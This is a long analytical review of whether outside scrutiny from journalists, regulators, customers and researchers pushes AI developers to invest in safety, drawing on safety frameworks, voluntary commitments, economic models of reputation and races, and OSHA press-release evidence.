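# How Much External Scrutiny Drives Safety Investment at AI Developers

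## The question, the kinds of scrutiny and what counts as safety investment

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models largely decide for themselves how much to spend on checking whether a model is dangerous and making it safer, though outsiders try to influence that decision. External scrutiny means attention from people outside a company, such as journalists, regulators, customers, investors or independent researchers, that can harm the company. Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer devotes to finding and reducing harms from its models, including the revenue it gives up by delaying or restricting a release. Two claims link scrutiny to safety investment. The first is that developers' safety practices respond to outside attention, and the second is that weaker attention in some markets lets developers release less-tested models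 there.

If outside attention keeps standards for testing high, those standards should be lower where there is little of it, for example in a language that few technology reporters read, in a country with no AI regulator, or at a small developer nobody writes about. If developers would test just as hard anyway, a lack of attention is much less worrying.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the standard economic argument that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because the costs are fixed and come up front while much of the benefit goes to others who paid nothing. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

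### Who can impose a cost, and how fast

Journalists can act fastest, since they can report a missing safety test on the day a model comes out. But they cannot fine a company, and their articles hurt it only if other people act on them. A company's reputational incentive is the loss of customers, staff, investors or political goodwill it expects if poor safety practice becomes known.

Regulators and other government bodies can impose larger costs through fines, orders and lost contracts, but they usually need a law first and may then have to defend their decision in court. In the US government's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the government acted quickly but the litigation was slow. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products, and the Department of War labelled the company a security risk. *Anthropic's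 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to give the government blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. So the outside pressure was for fewer restrictions. A study that measures only how much attention a company gets, not what it is for, will miss this.

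Customers cost a developer revenue by leaving or never buying. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protections, Nolan reports. A monthly subscriber can cancel at once, while a large firm that has built software on a model may need months to switch, so its departure comes later and costs the developer more. Investors react to much of the same news by changing the price at which they will supply capital.

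Independent researchers find and publish faults, but they too rely on others to impose a loss on the developer. Anyone can probe a public chatbot within hours of its release, but deeper testing needs the developer's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most third-party evaluation (testing by people outside the company) relies on public information and products. Developers who grant more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

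None of these groups sees much of a model that a company uses only internally. This gap matters most at frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that these companies increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited external oversight.

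### What safety investment looks like from outside

Safety investment takes several forms, and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

| Form | What it includes | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Safety researchers, security engineers, people who attack a model to find its failures | Job adverts, named teams, public departures; rarely a headcount |
| Computing power | Chips running safety experiments and tests | Total spending, in some cases; the safety share only if the company releases it |
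| Testing time | Pre-deployment testing, meaning safety tests before a model is available to users | The release date, but seldom the date on which testing began |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring, protection of the model's files against theft | How a public model handles dangerous requests; very little about security |
| Delayed or restricted releases | Revenue forgone | Announced delays, and geoblocking, which means switching a product or feature off for users in particular countries |

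An unannounced delay is the hardest of these to interpret, because from outside it looks the same as slow engineering.

Computing power, or compute, is in principle a good measure of safety investment. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that safety research, capability research and paying customers compete for the same chips, so a developer that assigns a chip to safety work gives up revenue or progress on its next model. But most public figures don't separate safety work from other uses. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that share includes capability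 research, internal use and free users as well as safety work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed that the public should be able to track how developers allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of the company's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026. If that week was typical, safety work accounted for less than $600 million of the quarter's bill, since research and development is only part of the total. The figure covers one week at one company and depends on that company's own definition of safety work, which matters because legitimate safety research can also make models more capable.

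Pledges are no easier to interpret. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to working out how to control AI more capable than people. The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, while OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year by one estimate (You). Even if the company kept the promise in full, that amount would be a small part of what it uses now.

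### Safety reports, safety frameworks and the limits of disclosure

Safety spending is mostly hidden, so people who study AI developers tend to study disclosure, meaning what a developer publishes about its safety work. Most of their material comes from two kinds of document.

A safety report, which companies call a model card or system card, accompanies a particular model and describes the safety tests run on it. The contents vary a great deal. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares several leading reports and finds that OpenAI's on GPT-5 covers test attacks by several outside organisations, biological risk, cybersecurity and deception, while xAI's on Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk. In a wider set of 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical categories often appeared less than half the time.

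A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, applied across its models, on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Most work the same way. The developer sets capability thresholds and tests new models against them. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, is a model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add protections against misuse and theft, and it must halt deployment or development if those protections fall short. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

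Neither kind of document shows how much a company spends on safety, and a company can publish a lot while doing little. A developer can warn that a model may generate harmful content without having tested anything, for example, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety sections that give this warning but don't name a test, a failure or the conditions under which the safeguards stop working.

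Frameworks can mislead more subtly, because companies revise them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the companies' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. A reader who trusts those accounts will credit companies with promises they have dropped. Still, a company that weakens a commitment does not necessarily test less.

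The opposite case is testing that the public doesn't hear about. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a six-page one three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promises. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google replied that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. If that is right, Google had paid for testing and was slow to describe it. But the evidence is Google's own statement, made under pressure five months after the release.

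Companies can also have decent reasons not to publish information. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that security concerns may keep a company from describing how it protects its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. So a company could suddenly publish much more after a scandal without changing its testing.

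### What companies have promised

Much of the evidence on disclosure comes from measuring developers against voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety practice that no law enforces. Governments have negotiated two main sets of these commitments.

Seven companies accepted the first at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. In the text of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promise to:

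1. test models through internal and external red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures, in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and societal risk;
2. work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell that audio or images came from AI;
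6. publish a report with each significant new model, covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal effects and the results of adversarial testing;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large social problems.

The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. Most of the eight items call for companies to do work, and the sixth is the main one that calls for them to publish anything. Outsiders can check the work only through what companies publish, and nobody set up a way to monitor it. Wang and colleagues later scored the companies on their public documents, and the scores varied widely.

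The second set dates from the AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. METR counts four more that have signed since. The companies' main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) require each company to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable; and explain how it will stay below them. A company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

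The Seoul text addresses investment more directly than the White House one. Companies agree to "continually invest" in their ability to carry out these steps and to assign "sufficient resources" to them. The text sets no amount and leaves each company to judge what is sufficient. The promise of public transparency also has an exception for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company should still share those details with trusted parties such as its home government, so it could keep this promise by showing officials information that the public never sees.

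### The problem of inference

If the developers with the most press coverage also test the most, that would not show that coverage causes testing. A very capable model attracts reporters because it is impressive, and it gets more testing because it could do more harm. Its developer probably also has more money. Capability and fame increase both scrutiny and investment, so the two would rise together even if scrutiny had no effect on investment. Formal commitments follow the same pattern, since both sets are aimed at the most advanced models.

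The White House scores illustrate the difficulty. Wang and colleagues' six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Earlier signatories also tended to score higher. Membership or outside attention might have improved these companies' conduct, or they may have scored well simply because they are rich and have large policy departments. The scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

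*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* does separate two of the factors. It examines models whose files anyone can download, and reports that the amount of safety wording in their cards is more closely associated with who made the model than with how popular it is. Cards from Meta and Google contain more of this wording than cards for Qwen, a Chinese model family. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the attention explanation, in which more popular models get fuller safety documentation regardless of who made them. It is weak because popularity and safety keywords are only rough measures of scrutiny and safety work, and because a developer's identity combines its country, lawyers, founders and general fame.

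Safety investment can also drive scrutiny. A developer that does a lot of safety work and talks about it gives reporters more to write about. Anthropic's 6% figure, for example, reached the press because Anthropic released it. The prospect of scrutiny can also have an effect before any coverage appears. A company that fears a scandal may test carefully enough to avoid one, and the record will then contain plenty of testing and little coverage.

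Ideally, we would know how the same company would have behaved under less attention. The closest substitutes are cases where attention varies but capability stays the same, such as when a scandal hits one of two similar firms or a company offers the same model in two countries with very different regulators and newspapers.

Even then, other motives, such as the founders' beliefs, could explain why a developer invests in safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Anthropic's legal structure protects its founders' influence. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Founders in that position could keep paying for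 safety work that other shareholders disliked, or ignore shareholders who wanted more of it.

Recruitment is a related motive, because researchers who worry about AI may refuse to join a company that neglects safety, or may leave it. The motive overlaps with reputation when candidates learn about a company from the press, but current staff can judge its practices for themselves.

Fear of liability can also motivate safety investment. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that cannot insure against a loss has a reason to prevent it even without external scrutiny, but that reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns.

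Developers also have a commercial reason to invest in safety, because they need products that work. The White House text itself describes robust red-teaming as "essential for building successful products", and it treats unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, which a company would want to protect from theft anyway.

These motives should lead to different behavior in markets that get less scrutiny. A developer that tests because its founders fear the technology should test as hard for a country that no journalist covers as for any other. One that fears lawsuits should take more care where courts award large damages. The effect of the commercial motive is hard to separate from that of scrutiny, because a company that tests to please paying customers will do less for languages and countries that bring in little money, and those often get little outside attention too.

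## Economic models of reputation and safety

Economists have long studied companies whose customers cannot judge a product before they buy it. AI developers fit that description, because nobody can tell from a conversation with a chatbot how thoroughly its developer tested it for safety. The economists' models show under what conditions scrutiny makes safety investment worth the money, but their numbers are invented, so they cannot be used to estimate how strongly a real developer responds to scrutiny.

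### Repeat customers and the price premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modeled a market in which no court enforces promises about quality and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers discover a product's quality only after paying, so only the threat of losing their future business can keep a seller honest. To make this threat as strong as possible, Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all.

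Even that may not be enough if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then earns nothing on its future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave, so it would earn more by cheating once and closing. Honesty is more profitable only if the price stays far enough above cost that future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached the same conclusion and also treated this premium over cost as repayment for what a firm spent building its reputation.

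In a simple version of the model, a firm sells at price p. Safe work costs it H per period, and unsafe work costs a smaller amount, L. The discount factor, D, is the value today of one unit of profit due next period. External scrutiny enters the model through x, the chance in each period that outsiders expose a firm that cuts corners. Once exposed, the firm sells nothing.

A firm that always works safely earns p − H in every period, which is worth (p − H)/(1 − D) in total. A firm that cuts corners earns p − L, but only until someone exposes it, so it can expect (p − L)/(1 − D(1 − x)). Safety pays if

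(p − H)/(1 − D) ≥ (p − L)/(1 − D(1 − x)).

Suppose the price is 10, safe work costs 6 and unsafe work costs 4. The firm then makes 4 per period from safe work and 6 from unsafe work. An exposure chance of about 6% per period is enough to keep the firm careful at a discount factor of 0.9, but the chance has to be 50% at a discount factor of 0.5. The table adds other discount factors and a lower price at which the careful firm makes 1 per period.

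| Discount factor | Exposure chance needed at a price of 10 | Exposure chance needed at a price of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | No chance is high enough |

The condition can also be written as p − H ≥ (r/x)(H − L), where r = (1 − D)/D is the interest rate that corresponds to D. This is the premium formula from an earlier working paper by Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, extended to allow for a chance that buyers miss the true quality. Shapiro pointed out that several other things have the same effect as a high interest rate: customers who buy rarely, long delays before anyone notices poor quality, reputations that change slowly, and qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase, such as "safety features".

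Developers in a race are likely to have a low discount factor, D, even if their managers are patient, because D also reflects the chance that the firm will still be in business to earn future profits. A developer that sees a 40% chance each year of losing its market to a rival and discounts money at 10% a year has an effective discount factor of about 0.55. In the example, it would have to face about a 42% chance of exposure each year to be deterred. If D falls below one third, even certain exposure does not deter it.

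Expected growth has the opposite effect. If a developer with a discount factor of 0.5 expects its profits to grow by 60% a year, next year's profit is worth 0.8 times this year's, and the required chance of exposure drops from 50% to 12.5%. A fast-growing company has a lot to lose from a scandal, provided it expects to survive long enough to benefit from the growth. A race therefore weakens the reputational incentive most at developers that fear they are about to drop out.

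A legal minimum standard makes reputation work better because it limits how much a firm can save by cutting corners. If the law raises the cost of the worst permissible work from 4 to 5 and the price stays at 10, the chance of exposure needed to deter this halves to 2.8% at a discount factor of 0.9. In Shapiro's model, buyers who want high quality gain because they pay a smaller premium for it, while buyers who would have preferred something cheaper and worse lose that option.

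Shapiro assumed that new companies have to sell at the price of the worst product until they have proved themselves. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) assumes that a newcomer has less reputation to damage and can get by with a lower level of safety than an established rival. Since safety work can reduce a model's performance, the newcomer needs less data to outperform the incumbent. Scrutiny that falls mainly on famous developers could therefore move customers toward companies that outsiders watch less. Similarly, exposure may be likely in one country and unlikely in another, so that safety is profitable in only one of them.

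All this depends on customers leaving after an exposure, which is an empirical question. Reputation also rewards good work only after a delay. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that because of this delay, a seller that sets its quality once and for all will choose a lower quality than it would if buyers could see everything.

### A market with journalists in it

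In the repeat-purchase model, exposure happens by chance. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) adds the press to the model and lets users decide whether to pay for its reporting.

In the model, developers make either a safe product or an unsafe one. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a careful news source that judges a developer correctly with probability q, or follow a careless source that is right half the time. Users pay for the careful source because investigations cost money, while the careless source is free.

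One user meets one developer in each round. The developer gains B if the user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs the developer S. The user gains G from a safe product and loses U, which is larger than G, from an unsafe one. The user pays a fee F to follow the careful source.

| User's strategy | User's payoff: safe product | User's payoff: unsafe product | Developer's payoff: safe product | Developer's payoff: unsafe product |
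|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt none | 0 | 0 | −S | 0 |
| Adopt all | G | −U | B − S | B |
| Follow careless source | G/2 | −U/2 | B/2 − S | B/2 |
| Follow careful source | qG − F | −(1 − q)U − F | qB − S | (1 − q)B |

Both populations then evolve by replicator dynamics, a standard rule in evolutionary game theory under which a strategy spreads when it earns more than its population's average and declines when it earns less. The rule represents people and firms copying whoever is doing well.

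If every user follows the careful source, a safe developer earns qB − S and an unsafe one earns (1 − q)B. Safe work pays only if

(2q − 1)B > S.

With B at 0.4, the value the researchers used, a source that is right 90% of the time makes safety worth up to 0.32, while one that is right 60% of the time makes it worth only 0.08. A source that is right half the time makes safety worth nothing, however many people read that source.

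The left side is proportional to the share of users who follow the careful source, because all other users treat safe and unsafe developers alike. Even accurate reporting therefore gives developers little incentive to work safely in this model if few users read it. If q is 0.9 and safety costs 0.2, at least 62.5% of users must follow the source for safe work to be profitable. If safety costs 0.1, about 31% is enough.

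Users have their own calculation to make. Compared with adopting everything, following the careful source saves a user from most unsafe products. But it costs the fee, and sometimes a false alarm puts the user off a safe product. If y is the share of developers that are safe, following the source is the better choice while

qU(1 − y) − (1 − q)Gy > F.

With q at 0.9, U at 0.8, G at 0.4 and F at 0.05, users do better to adopt everything without reading the source once about 88% of developers are safe. Even a free source would lose its readers at about 95%, because users would then lose more from false alarms than they gain from warnings.

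There is also a lower limit. When fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, users do best to avoid AI products, so no developer earns anything by being safe. With these numbers, the press can discipline developers only when the share of safe developers is between the two limits.

When Correia da Fonseca and colleagues started their model with half the developers safe and users spread evenly over the four strategies, the populations cycled. Users followed the careful source, developers became safer, users stopped checking, unsafe developers spread, and users went back to checking. When only 45% of developers were safe at the start and all else was the same, the market collapsed until every developer was unsafe and no user adopted anything. That collapsed state is stable, but a state in which all developers are safe and all users adopt is unstable, because any developer could then stop paying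 for safety without losing a customer.

The researchers also tested 1,172,286 starting points, with safety and information each costing 0.1. The market collapsed in 38.6% of these cases and kept cycling in the rest. Cooperation broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25 or information more than about 0.35. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, random changes of strategy let the market escape even from total collapse.

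The 38.6% figure is calculated by weighting every starting point equally, but real markets don't begin at random ones, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that a real market will fail. The model's explanation of complacency, that people have little reason to pay for warnings when nearly all products are safe, applies better to real markets because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

The model also assumes that the careful source can detect whether a developer did the safety work. Real journalists mostly cannot, and often have to rely on what developers disclose. If a developer can produce equally convincing documents without doing the work, at a cost smaller than S, reporters who judge by documents will treat it like a safe developer, and it will earn more than a developer that did the work. This kind of scrutiny rewards disclosure but does not change the incentive to invest in safety.

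### One provider and its business customers

Many people use AI models through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one AI provider and several client firms that compete with each other. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the reputational damage or pays the penalty, while the provider does neither in the main version of the model.

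The provider moves first, choosing how much to invest in safety. Each client then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much safety work of its own to add, and decides how much to produce. Safety investment here means collecting data and training the model on it, so that accidents become rarer. A client's cost per unit is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the provider's safety data and k is the client's own. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and makes the provider's general data less useful to a travel agency than data about travel. The term b measures how much avoidable accidents cost the client, and β how quickly more data reduces them. Stronger scrutiny of clients would raise b.

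Each client aims for a fixed total of safety and adds whatever the provider doesn't provide. If the target is 100 and the provider's work is worth 60 to the client, the client adds 40. If the provider does more, the client does less, but the total doesn't fall. The target rises more slowly than the cost of accidents, b. When β equals 1, it grows with the square root of b, so accidents have to become four times as costly before clients want twice as much safety.

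The provider can profit from safety work because clients will pay more for a safer model, and one round of training benefits every client at once. It may still invest too little, because it pays the whole cost of training before the parties bargain over fees, and each client then keeps a share of the gain. With a flat subscription fee, an even split of the gain from each deal and ρ equal to one half, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider invests about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but they negotiate one by one.

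This shortfall doesn't make the final products less safe as long as clients are still adding safety work of their own, but it wastes money because each client repeats work the provider could have done once for all of them. Total safety suffers when the best outcome for the industry requires the provider to exceed the level of safety that clients would pay for by themselves.

Competition among clients has mixed effects on safety investment. Each client wants to be safer than its rivals because lower accident costs win business, so clients generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. But fierce competition also reduces the profits that a safer product would protect, which can lower total safety investment.

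A minimum standard for the clients' products has no effect if it is below the level of safety they already aim for. If it is higher, clients raise their safety to meet it, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum standard for the provider's model raises the provider's investment. Clients may invest less in response, but never by enough to lower the total. A moderate standard for the provider's model can also increase the industry's profit, because it makes the provider do work that the clients wanted but could not arrange to pay for.

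Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak regulation backfired and reduced safety. In Tsoy's model, strict rules can also do harm by reducing profit so much that clients stop using the AI model or the provider leaves the market. He also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that reveal the true level of investment. This is a demanding assumption because outsiders see so little of developers' safety work.

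The model also suggests that scrutiny can affect a developer indirectly. Tsoy extends the model to make the provider liable for accidents. If a regulator only divides the existing liability between the provider and its clients, neither investment nor anyone's profit changes, because the provider passes on its share through higher fees. Criticism of a travel agency could therefore influence the developer whose AI model it uses, as long as the agency can tell which AI models are safer when it negotiates the fee.

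Tsoy's model covers frequent, smaller errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data, but it leaves out catastrophic risks. Clients can put a price on the smaller errors, but they have much less reason to pay a provider to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't the provider's customers. The model is good evidence that profit can support some kinds of safety investment, but not that profit can be relied on to prevent the worst harms.

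### Races between developers

Customers matter less if developers care mainly about being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), later published in *AI and Society*, analyses a race to build the first transformative AI. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

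A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. Against that, it wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

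s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that is more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

If the two teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader can see how close the other team is and takes more risk when the gap is small. Much outside scrutiny focuses on which developer has the best model, but publishing capability scores would raise the danger in this race.

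The model by Armstrong and colleagues includes no regulator or journalist, but a penalty for carelessness is easy to add. If a team that takes no precautions loses t, and this loss falls linearly as the team becomes more careful, the safety level becomes μ(1/n + t)/e. With five teams, and μ and e still at 1, raising safety from 0.2 to 0.5 requires a t of 0.3, so a careless team must expect to lose 30% of what winning is worth. An ordinary fine or a week of bad press will therefore have little effect on a developer that expects enormous profits from winning.

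People in a laboratory behave somewhat differently from the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe work moved a player ahead by 1.5 steps instead of 1. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, it also earned 1.4 more per round whatever the other player did. But it carried a growing chance of a setback for players who won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

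The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but participants made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. A participant's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, but the other player's behaviour did. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90% higher in the fullest analyses. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the results need repeating. If companies behave similarly, a larger penalty for one developer may achieve less than a credible sign that its rivals are being careful too.

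Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, respond to race models in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that competition can make companies skimp on safety, but they believe many companies would prefer to be more careful if others did the same. This is a collective action problem, which industries sometimes solve. Cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another, gain a lot by cooperating and would all suffer badly if nobody did. It is also more likely when a company loses little if a rival breaks its word and gains little by breaking its own.

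They also question whether such models describe the race accurately. Being first is not always an advantage, because later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. There may also be no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. In that kind of race, developers deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to stop honouring it.

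This is a fair objection to treating a race to the bottom as inevitable. But repeated dealings restrain only companies that value the future, as in the repeat-purchase model, and trust is hard to sustain when no developer can see what the others do. Askell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, opening more of AI development to appropriate oversight. Scrutiny would then serve not only to punish but also to let a careful developer check that others are being careful too.

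### Hidden, untraceable and fatal harms

Reputation protects people only if someone notices the harm. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that good firms can end up with more customers even when people judge quality imperfectly after using a product, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. That works for faults that many users run into, but not for a danger that would cause an accident once in a century. If such an accident were the only way to discover that a developer had skipped its tests, the chance of exposure would be 1% a year. In the worked example, the developer would then have to value next year's profit at 98% or more of this year's for the tests to pay for themselves. Outside testers can raise the chance of exposure before an accident happens, but only for models they can access, which excludes most of those a company uses internally.

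People also have to know whose model caused the harm. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers can identify the firm, and note that otherwise the whole industry loses future sales. If the public blames all five developers equally, and the guilty one therefore loses only a fifth of its business in a scandal, the chance of exposure needed rises from about 6% to 28% at a discount factor of 0.9. An investigator who finds a fake video or a piece of malicious code may not be able to tell which model produced it. Victims who were never the developer's customers also have no purchases to withhold.

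The last assumption is that customers can punish the company in the next period by going elsewhere. A severe enough disaster may leave no customers to do so. Even if customers can leave, the company can lose only what it is worth. In the worked example, a careful firm earns 4 in every period, which is worth 40 today at a discount factor of 0.9. It can lose at most 40 through exposure, whether the harm it causes amounts to 50 or 50 million, so the reputational incentive has the same limit as the fear of liability.

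## Studies that compare firms exposed in public with firms that were not

Economic models can show why the threat of exposure should make firms more careful. To test whether it does, researchers compare firms that got bad publicity with similar firms that didn't. Such comparisons are hard to arrange because the worst offenders usually get the bad publicity, and they may differ from other firms in many ways. The most convincing studies use cases where an accident of timing or bureaucracy determined which firms the public heard about. Most of these studies cover industries much older than AI.

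### Bad publicity and the firms next door

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines those that break safety rules. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. OSHA never announced the threshold, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it. It was partly luck whether a firm was fined $39,000 or $41,000, since some inspectors are stricter than others.

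Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to measure how publicity about one firm affects others. He looked at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres, where managers and workers were most likely to have seen the news. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near firms fined just above the threshold than near those fined just below it. But OSHA followed its rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, which is a 73% drop from the usual 2.3.

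That percentage is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is more than the average workplace had. The evidence for some effect is much stronger. In a 2017 draft, Johnson repeated the analysis with made-up thresholds and found no effect at any of them. Nearby firms in other industries didn't improve either. Johnson also counted inspections that OSHA opened because of a death or the hospitalisation of several workers, and found 47% fewer of them near firms just above the real threshold, so employers had done more than improve their paperwork.

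Johnson's best-known figure is that OSHA would have to carry out 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) explains where it comes from. In the three years after a release, OSHA inspects about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres and finds about 30% fewer violations. Earlier research estimated that an ordinary inspection reduces violations at the same workplace by 48% by the next visit. Multiplying 311 by 30 and dividing by 48 gives 194, which is close to the published 210. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, and its figure was 40 inspections.

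Both versions leave out any effect an inspection has on neighbours who hear about it. OSHA can only publicise what its inspectors have already found, so press releases couldn't replace inspections.

The evidence on the firms that OSHA named is weaker. Inspectors later found 1.4 fewer violations at firms just above the threshold than at firms just below it, but this estimate comes from only 468 inspections. When Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.64 violations, which could easily be due to chance.

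Employers seem to have feared their own workers' reactions most. Workers who read that a firm like theirs is dangerous can demand safer conditions, demand higher pay, or leave. Unions make such demands harder to ignore. After a press release, violations within 10 kilometres fell by about 1.8 per inspection in areas with strong unions and not at all in areas with weak ones. This explanation is less certain than the main result because areas with strong unions differ in other ways.

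Customers can also react. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

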